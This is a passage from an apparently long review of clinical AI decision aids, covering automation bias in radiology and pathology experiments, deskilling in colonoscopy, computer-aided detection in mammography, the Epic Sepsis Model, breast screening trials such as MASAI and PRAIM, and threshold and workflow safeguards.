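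*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) used real images and a commercial AI. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging graded 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they graded them again, this time with access to the AI's output and their own first answers. They changed the category in only 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), and the changes mostly helped. Of the breasts that two experts rated suspicious (BI-RADS category 4 or 5), the residents identified 72.0% at first and 82.3% with AI, without raising more false alarms.

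Some of that gain may come from the second look itself, which we can't rule out because no residents re-read the cases without AI. The experts' opinion was the only reference standard, so we don't know how many of the extra findings were cancer. Seeing their earlier answers probably made the residents more reluctant to change them, whether the change would have been right or wrong.

Experience may also affect whether readers notice an AI's warnings about its own reliability. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without AI. The AI gave a diagnosis and labelled its confidence as high or low. The pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% without AI to 88.8% with it.

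Pathologists still missed cancer in 35 of 312 AI-aided readings of slides that contained it. In 19 of those readings, the AI had also missed the cancer, always with low confidence. Specialists in head and neck pathology tended to choose a diagnosis close to cancer even when they were wrong, while less experienced pathologists accepted the AI's diagnosis of normal or mildly abnormal tissue. These 19 readings involved six slides, and pathologists reading without AI had recognised the cancer on four of them. In another 15 readings, the AI correctly reported cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and diagnosed a precancerous change.

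### Ten seconds per slide

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested whether time pressure makes readers easier to mislead. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

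The AI was a working model trained on one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Overall, it reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful reversals by treating an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), a participant whose unaided estimate was correct followed the AI to an incorrect one. In 29, a participant followed the AI from an incorrect estimate to a correct one. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

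The reversals were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. This is plausible, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

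There is somewhat better evidence that participants relied on the AI more when they were in a hurry. The researchers measured reliance by comparing how far a participant's final estimate was from the first one and from the AI's:

*reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)*

A participant who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, which ran from under 5 years to over 15.

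However, the formula ignores the direction of the change, so if the same person settles on 10%, moving away from the AI, the score is still 0.25. Two hurried estimates of the same image will probably differ more than two careful ones, so part of the increase could come from guesswork rather than reliance on the AI. A score near 0.5 isn't in itself a sign of bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that moving about halfway towards good, independent advice is generally rational. A fixed countdown is also an artificial kind of pressure. Pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases.

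The 7% reversal rate is not directly comparable with the error rates of 54% to 80% that Dratsch and colleagues found in mammography, because the denominators differ. The 7% is a share of all AI-supported assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist had already been wrong. The mammography rates cover only cases with wrong AI suggestions, and they include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

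We can roughly convert one into the other by assuming that, without advice, Dratsch's radiologists would have read the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions as accurately as they read the other 28 with correct ones. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by 37 percentage points on 30% of the cases, causing errors in about 11% of all 40 readings. For the inexperienced group, the figure would be 18%. Most of Rosbach's participants had more than 15 years of experience, so 11% is the fairer comparison with their 7%.

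Differences between the tasks could explain the rest of the gap. A radiologist had to choose the exact BI-RADS category, while a pathologist could move a long way towards a wrong estimate without crossing 25%. The pathologists also hadn't started with ten correct suggestions. But the AI may not have caused all of their 38 reversals, because people's estimates of the same image vary from day to day.

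### Training in the use of AI

If experience offers some protection against automation bias, training might offer it sooner. The evidence people often cite first is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial by Qazi and colleagues that Zwaan and colleagues criticised. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

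The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

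The physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the planted-error group. Both groups received good advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the adjusted loss would be about 28 points.

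The trial therefore shows that planted errors can mislead trained physicians even when they are free to ignore the AI. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points or 40 on the cases with errors. The trial also doesn't show that the AI did net harm, because no group worked without it. If these physicians would have scored 73% alone, then advice that was wrong half the time left them no worse off, and error-free advice improved their scores by about 12 points.

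To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take it or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. If the course works, the trained group should reject more of the wrong advice (a higher RSR) without rejecting more of the right advice (which would lower RAIR). Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial, by Qazi and colleagues, bearing on whether training protects clinicians.

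Other experiments give indirect evidence that a short introduction is not enough. The pathologists who accepted low-confidence verdicts had received a video tutorial and a written guide. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment still combined the AI's output poorly with their own judgment after studying 50 examples of it. Even the 20-hour course left room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians took a similar test in which the AI's answers contained errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw cues about the answers' likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the answers.

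The most promising proposals would let clinicians practise on mistakes. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a teaching method in which senior residents present selected reading errors to junior ones. Such exercises could teach a radiologist which kinds of cancer a particular tool tends to miss, which is more useful than a general warning that AI can be wrong. But these proposals are still recommendations, and a clinician who expects a planted error in an exercise may be less alert during months of mostly correct output.

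### Whether using AI erodes unaided skill

Clinicians need their own skill to notice when an AI is wrong. If they lose some of that skill through using the AI, they will become easier to mislead and will do worse whenever the AI is unavailable.

The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. Without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

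The fall is large enough to matter, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and once the software was available, doctors may have examined different kinds of patients without it. In expert reactions collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

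Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The inexperienced doctors had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

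| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

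The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They were still learning, and well over a year passed between the first and last phases, so we might have expected them to improve even without AI. If the software had slowed their learning, their results could still have looked stable. Also, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Doctors who are used to waiting for a mark may search less actively without the software, but this decline may be a habit that fades once they stop using AI altogether.

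A third study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). These doctors also switched between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it took place at a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its research team.

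Some tools may teach clinicians to make fewer mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and gives a red alert for a serious problem. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. The clinicians who saw alerts had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

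This tool responds to what the clinician has already decided, which may make it better for training than software that marks a polyp before the doctor has found it. But because the same tool produced the ratings, the clinicians may also have learned to write notes that it rated well. The clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

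## From misled readers to harmed patients: tools in use

An aid that sometimes misleads clinicians can still help patients overall if it is right often enough. For cancer detection, the outcome depends on three numbers: the share of cancers the aid misses (*m*), the rise in readers' sensitivity on the cancers it flags (*g*), and the fall in their sensitivity on the cancers it misses (*l*). The overall change in sensitivity is:

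*change = (1 − m) × g − m × l*

The gain and the loss cancel out when *m* equals *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). An aid raises readers' overall sensitivity if its miss rate is below this point and lowers it if the rate is higher.

The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues gives a value of 0.32 for *l*, but none for *g*. If *g* is 0.05, close to the 5.5-point rise in sensitivity across all cancers in the Dutch-led mammography experiment described earlier, the break-even miss rate is about 13.5%. With an aid that misses 10% of 1,000 cancers, readers would then find 45 more of the cancers it flags and 32 fewer of those it misses, a net gain of 13 cancers, or 1.3 percentage points. With an aid that misses 20%, they would find 40 more of the flagged cancers and 64 fewer of the missed ones, a net loss of 24 cancers, or 2.4 points.

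The break-even point is very sensitive to these assumptions. The 12-point loss in the table is the part of the fall in that experiment that a general reluctance to recall women would not explain.

| | Loss of 32 points on missed cancers | Loss of 12 points on missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5 points on flagged cancers | 13.5% | 29% |
| Gain of 10 points on flagged cancers | 24% | 45% |

A loss measured on selected cases may also not apply in a clinic. Readers can only lose cancers they would otherwise have found, and the readers in the experiment found 71% of the AI's misses without help. In practice, an AI often misses cancers that people miss too. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a commercial AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but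 to only 44.5% of interval cancers. If we count every cancer without the highest score as missed, *m* is 6.5% for the screen-detected cancers and 55.5% for the interval cancers. But screening had already failed to detect the interval cancers, so a low score from the AI could do little further damage. The miss rate and the loss must therefore be measured on the same set of cancers.

The loss could also be larger in a clinic, where readers rarely see the AI make a mistake and may be less wary of it.

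The difficulty of a case affects both how much a program helps when it is right and how much it harms when it is wrong. Pathologists in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* classified liver cancers with and without a program. On the hardest cases, their accuracy was 76% unaided, 95% when the program was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. The unaided figures cover all the cases at each level of difficulty, so part of each fall may come from the program making its mistakes on harder slides. Still, a hospital that sees many difficult cases could expect both more help and more harm from such a program than one that sees few.

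### Twelve harmful reversals in 5,264 diagnoses

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested an AI that was rarely wrong. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without it, at least four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. The tasks included checking frozen sections (slides prepared during surgery) for cancer and identifying where a tumour had spread from. The pathologists were right in 91.7% of cases with AI and 83.2% without it. The four junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones by 4.4.

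The AI's output was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of these. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI at best failed to correct a mistake and may have reinforced it. The other 12, or 0.2% of all AI-assisted diagnoses, met the researchers' strict definition of harm, in which a pathologist was right without AI but adopted the AI's wrong answer when using it. By comparison, 477 diagnoses were wrong without AI and right with it.

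The harm was small mainly because the AI made few errors. The pathologists were not especially resistant to its wrong advice. In the cases the AI got wrong, at most 39 of their 120 unaided diagnoses were right, and they gave up at least 12 of those (about 30% or more) for the AI's answer.

The errors also fell on cases where the pathologists' accuracy was already low and could not drop much further. Without AI, they were wrong on at least two-thirds of these cases, compared with about a sixth of all cases.

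The number 12 is uncertain, partly because the 120 diagnoses come from only 15 cases, each seen by eight people. Another 20 diagnoses went from right to wrong without meeting the definition of harm from the AI, which suggests that pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide for other reasons. The trial also took place at a single institution. If the AI erred in 20% of cases elsewhere and pathologists reacted the same way, harmful reversals would rise from 0.2% of diagnoses to about 2%, and the AI would have fewer chances to correct mistakes.

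### Computer-aided detection in mammography

An aid can lead to more healthy people being sent for tests, so sensitivity alone is not enough to judge it. This happened with computer-aided detection (CAD), older mammogram software that the FDA approved in 1998.

Early experiments on selected cases were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 old screening mammograms, including 31 from women who later developed interval cancers. Radiologists identified the women with cancer in 32% of readings without CAD and 42% with it. But they also recalled more healthy women, 17% without CAD and 24% with it. The software had marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases.

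Because healthy women greatly outnumber women with cancer, those two similar-sized changes would affect very different numbers of women. If two in every 1,000 women screened had a cancer of this kind, the changes would lead radiologists to find one more cancer and recall about 350 more healthy women for every 5,000 screened.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. Within a few years, radiologists were using CAD for almost three-quarters of US screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician.

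*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) describes the study that first seriously damaged CAD's reputation. A team led by Joshua Fenton collected data on more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. The table shows the results.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
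| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in false alarms and biopsies was statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found were not. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Fenton's team estimated that finding one more cancer with CAD would mean recalling about 157 women and performing 15 biopsies.

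Ridley reports several objections from CAD's defenders. Andy Smith, of the company that owned the software's maker, pointed out that the women at facilities with and without CAD were different. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, added that the radiologists who used CAD were less experienced. These objections weaken the comparison between facilities, but they matter less for the table, which compares the same seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. Smith also said that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant, but the change in false alarms was.

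Another objection was that radiologists might still have been learning to use CAD. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, and that leaving out the first three months hardly changed the results.

The harder dispute concerned ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. After the facilities adopted CAD, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers they found. Stephen Feig, a radiology professor, saw this as a benefit because he believed most DCIS detected by mammography would become invasive. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop too slowly ever to cause harm, or that later mammograms would still catch them early. The study could not settle the dispute because it had no data on what would have happened to the women without treatment.

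Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, blamed the lower accuracy on the software's many false marks. He also warned radiologists not to dismiss a suspicious area because CAD had not marked it, a mistake that Alberdi and colleagues suspected their British readers had made.

Later studies found less harm but still no benefit. A follow-up by Fenton's team covered 1.6 million mammograms. NEJM Clinician reports that after facilities adopted CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

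Digital mammograms gave a similar result. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital screening mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, however, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. This is what we would expect if the absence of marks falsely reassured radiologists. But this is a subgroup result, and mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD, so the difference could also come from the places where the radiologists used it or the women they saw there.

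The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it, a more favourable conclusion than that of the American studies. If two readers find more cancers than one, CAD must have helped the single reader in that trial. The American data do not show this benefit. The trial had the stronger design, but the American studies show what happened when facilities chose to buy the software and radiologists used it as they liked.

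### An alert for sepsis

Researchers could compare radiologists' results with and without mammography software, but hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had shown how well it worked. The model is part of the electronic records system sold by Epic Systems, and it predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from a patient's records, and it can alert staff when the score is high.

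In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how the model performed on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), yet it generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

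Staff had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model identified, which left at most 183 it could have helped. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to reach one of those 183 patients.

These are errors by the model, and the study did not measure how clinicians reacted to them. A nurse who saw no alert may have taken its absence as a sign the patient was safe, or may have paid it no attention. The 1,709 patients the model missed therefore cannot all be counted as missed diagnoses, and many of them probably received prompt treatment.

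Epic's own evaluation had given much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Timing matters because an alert is of little use after the doctor has started treatment. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion could raise the score.

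The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A reliable alert would be especially valuable in those hospitals.

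Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital can train the new version on its own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

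The new model is better, but it still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would need to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

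Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model saved lives. Their figures may also leave out some of its failures, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If neither the staff nor the model detected a patient's sepsis, the data would count that patient as healthy and the model as correct.

### Modern AI in breast screening

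The best evidence that a decision aid can help patients comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested modern AI on hundreds of thousands of women. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women mentioned earlier, researchers randomly assigned each woman to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

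Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

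Interval cancers are a more important result, because they include the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, 75 compared with 89, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

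Much of the rise in sensitivity comes from cancers that might not have appeared for years. Based on the published figures, screening found an estimated 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and about 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding them earlier may still save lives, but the trial has not measured that.

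Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study, called PRAIM, was not randomised, and the two radiologists who read each mammogram each chose whether to use AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, with AI radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

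More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. This raises the same argument Fenton and Feig had about CAD. Unlike CAD, though, modern AI found more cancers without increasing recalls.

Other programmes have had similar results:

- *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.
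- In a second Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists without it found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.
- In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 old mammograms. Counting every cancer that appeared within 39 months, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and that of the first human reader was 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's.

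The British researchers also ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. An AI's miss rate on past images may therefore not hold for new ones.

#### Results in other fields

Elsewhere in medicine, aids have often made little difference on average. Examples from the studies described earlier are the software for lung clots, AI for experienced Norwegian colonoscopists, and GPT-4 in the randomised trial with diagnostic cases.

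A null result can mean that clinicians ignored the aid or, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, that gains on some cases offset losses on others. The clot data can't show which happened, because the number of diagnoses could stay the same even if clinicians made some new correct diagnoses and some new mistakes.

### Why experiments show harm and screening trials show benefit

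Pesapane contrasts the eye-tracking experiment with a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to the human reader rather than the algorithm. But both results could hold for the same readers. In the eye-tracking experiment, sensitivity fell sharply only for cancers the AI had missed, while a detection rate covers all cancers, and a good AI flags most of them.

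The screening trials average results over the cancers the AI flagged and those it missed in the same way. Suppose an AI misses 13% of cancers and readers' overall sensitivity rises by 6.7 percentage points, the rise seen in MASAI. That could come from a gain of 7.7 points on the flagged cancers and no loss on the others, or from a gain of 12.5 points on the flagged cancers and a loss of 32 points on the missed ones. Overall sensitivity alone can't distinguish these cases, so a trial that reports only that figure does not contradict the experiments.

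The mix of cases also makes errors less visible in practice than in an enriched test set. Most women who attend screening are healthy, and many of the cancers are either obvious enough for both the AI and the radiologist to find or too faint for either. Wrong AI output changes the diagnosis only in the cases in between.

A second reader can catch some of the remaining errors. Suppose two radiologists would each independently find 70% of the cancers that an AI misses, and the programme considers recalling a woman if either radiologist suspects cancer. Together they would find 91%. If the AI misled both, so that each found only 40%, they would together find 64%. If only one of them saw the AI's output, they would together find 82%. Real readers tend to miss the same faint cancers, so the actual benefit of a second reader is smaller, but it clearly helps if one reader works without the AI. For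 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI.

MASAI gave women less of this protection. A cancer with a score below 10 went to a single radiologist, who could see that the AI had rated it less suspicious. In the Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI scored 12.9% of screen-detected cancers below 10. The trial's good overall results suggest that screening gained more from the AI's correct marks than it lost on cancers with these lower scores, but they do not show how many of those cancers the radiologists reading alone missed.

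PRAIM also differed from most experiments in when radiologists saw the AI's output. The "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal that the AI had classified as highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist decided whether to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of those recalls found cancer, roughly twice the share for recalls in the AI group as a whole. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alert, because the other radiologist may already have been suspicious.

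#### Mammograms that the AI tagged as normal

The AI in PRAIM also tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal". Radiologists who used the AI could see this tag in their worklist, and it could falsely reassure them. They read tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. The AI also assessed the control group's mammograms, but no radiologist saw its output, so we can compare what happened to the mammograms it tagged as normal in both groups.

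| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by several radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Per mammogram, radiologists in the AI group found a little over half as many of these cancers as the control group did. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36, or 16 more than they did. We would expect this result if the tag led radiologists to overlook cancers.

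The table also shows that radiologists sent these mammograms for discussion and recalled the women slightly more often than in the control group. If the tag had made them less suspicious, both rates should have been lower. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is close to what chance could produce. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed in ways the tag did not capture.

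Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the AI group in PRAIM would still have had a higher detection rate than the control group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, and every cancer among them had been missed, the AI group's rate would still have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. This comparison doesn't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because the published results cover detection and recalls but not interval cancers.

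### Few records of individual harm

There are few documented cases in which a tool's wrong output contributed to a patient's misdiagnosis. To establish that it did, an investigator would need to know what the tool displayed, whether the clinician looked at it before deciding, and what the clinician would have decided without it, but a patient's record normally contains only the final report.

The closest evidence of harm is usually a count of patients whose disease both the tool and the clinician missed. One example is the group of 18 women, mentioned at the start, who were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a normal screening result. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, eight of the cancers were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on MRI and one by chance on CT. A low AI score may have reassured some of the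 radiologists, but both they and the AI may have missed the cancers because there was little to see.

Reviewing the images afterwards can narrow this down. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the three-dimensional mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had appeared. They judged that screening had clearly missed eight of the cancers and that another ten had shown significant early signs. For 19 women, they could see nothing even in hindsight. An AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11. Cases where the cancer was visible but the AI marked the wrong place would be good ones to check for harm from the software, though the review can't show what a radiologist would have done on seeing the mark.

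Records also tend to capture an aid's successes better than its failures. PRAIM's software recorded each time a radiologist called a mammogram normal, saw an alert and changed the decision, so researchers could count the 204 cancers found this way. If a radiologist noticed a faint shadow, saw the "normal" tag and decided not to report the shadow, the software recorded only a normal reading.

Clinicians are unlikely to fill this gap by reporting the errors themselves. Pesapane observes that radiologists know when they are tired but don't notice their own automation bias. Reporting is also harder because of the delay before a missed cancer is found. For the 18 women with missed cancers, the median time between the normal screening result and the diagnosis was 239 days, and by then the radiologist would probably not remember what the AI had shown.

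## Design measures that limit the harm from wrong output

Hospitals can rarely identify patients harmed by a tool's error, so designers have to choose safeguards based mainly on experiments and reasoning about how errors arise. Researchers have tested some safeguards on clinicians who were seeing wrong output, but others are supported only by simulations or advice.

| Measure | What it should prevent | Tests with clinicians and wrong output |
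|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Misses or false flags by the tool | Mostly indirect, from experiments on each kind of error |
| Recording the reader's opinion first | Anchoring on the output | Several, with little sign of benefit |
| Showing output only on request | Anchoring and distraction | Under way |
| Withholding uncertain output | Undue trust in shaky output | One early mammography study |
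| Dividing cases between AI and human | Mistakes in combining two opinions | Mostly simulations using past readings |
| Independent double reading | One misled reader deciding alone | A large study of old mammograms |
| Keeping a language model's analysis separate | An AI opinion that copies the doctor's | None, only simulations without doctors |

### Choosing the threshold

Moving a given model's threshold reduces either misses or false flags but increases the other. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for healthy women and one, centred higher, for women with cancer. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls if 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer.

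| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers the tool misses | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.7% | 12 | 420 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 6 | 990 |
| 95% | 82.1% | 3 | 1,780 |
| 98% | 69.5% | 1 | 3,030 |

Each further increase in sensitivity adds more false flags per extra cancer flagged. Going from 80% to 90% adds about 95 false flags for each extra cancer, going from 90% to 95% adds about 260, and going from 95% to 98% adds about 700.

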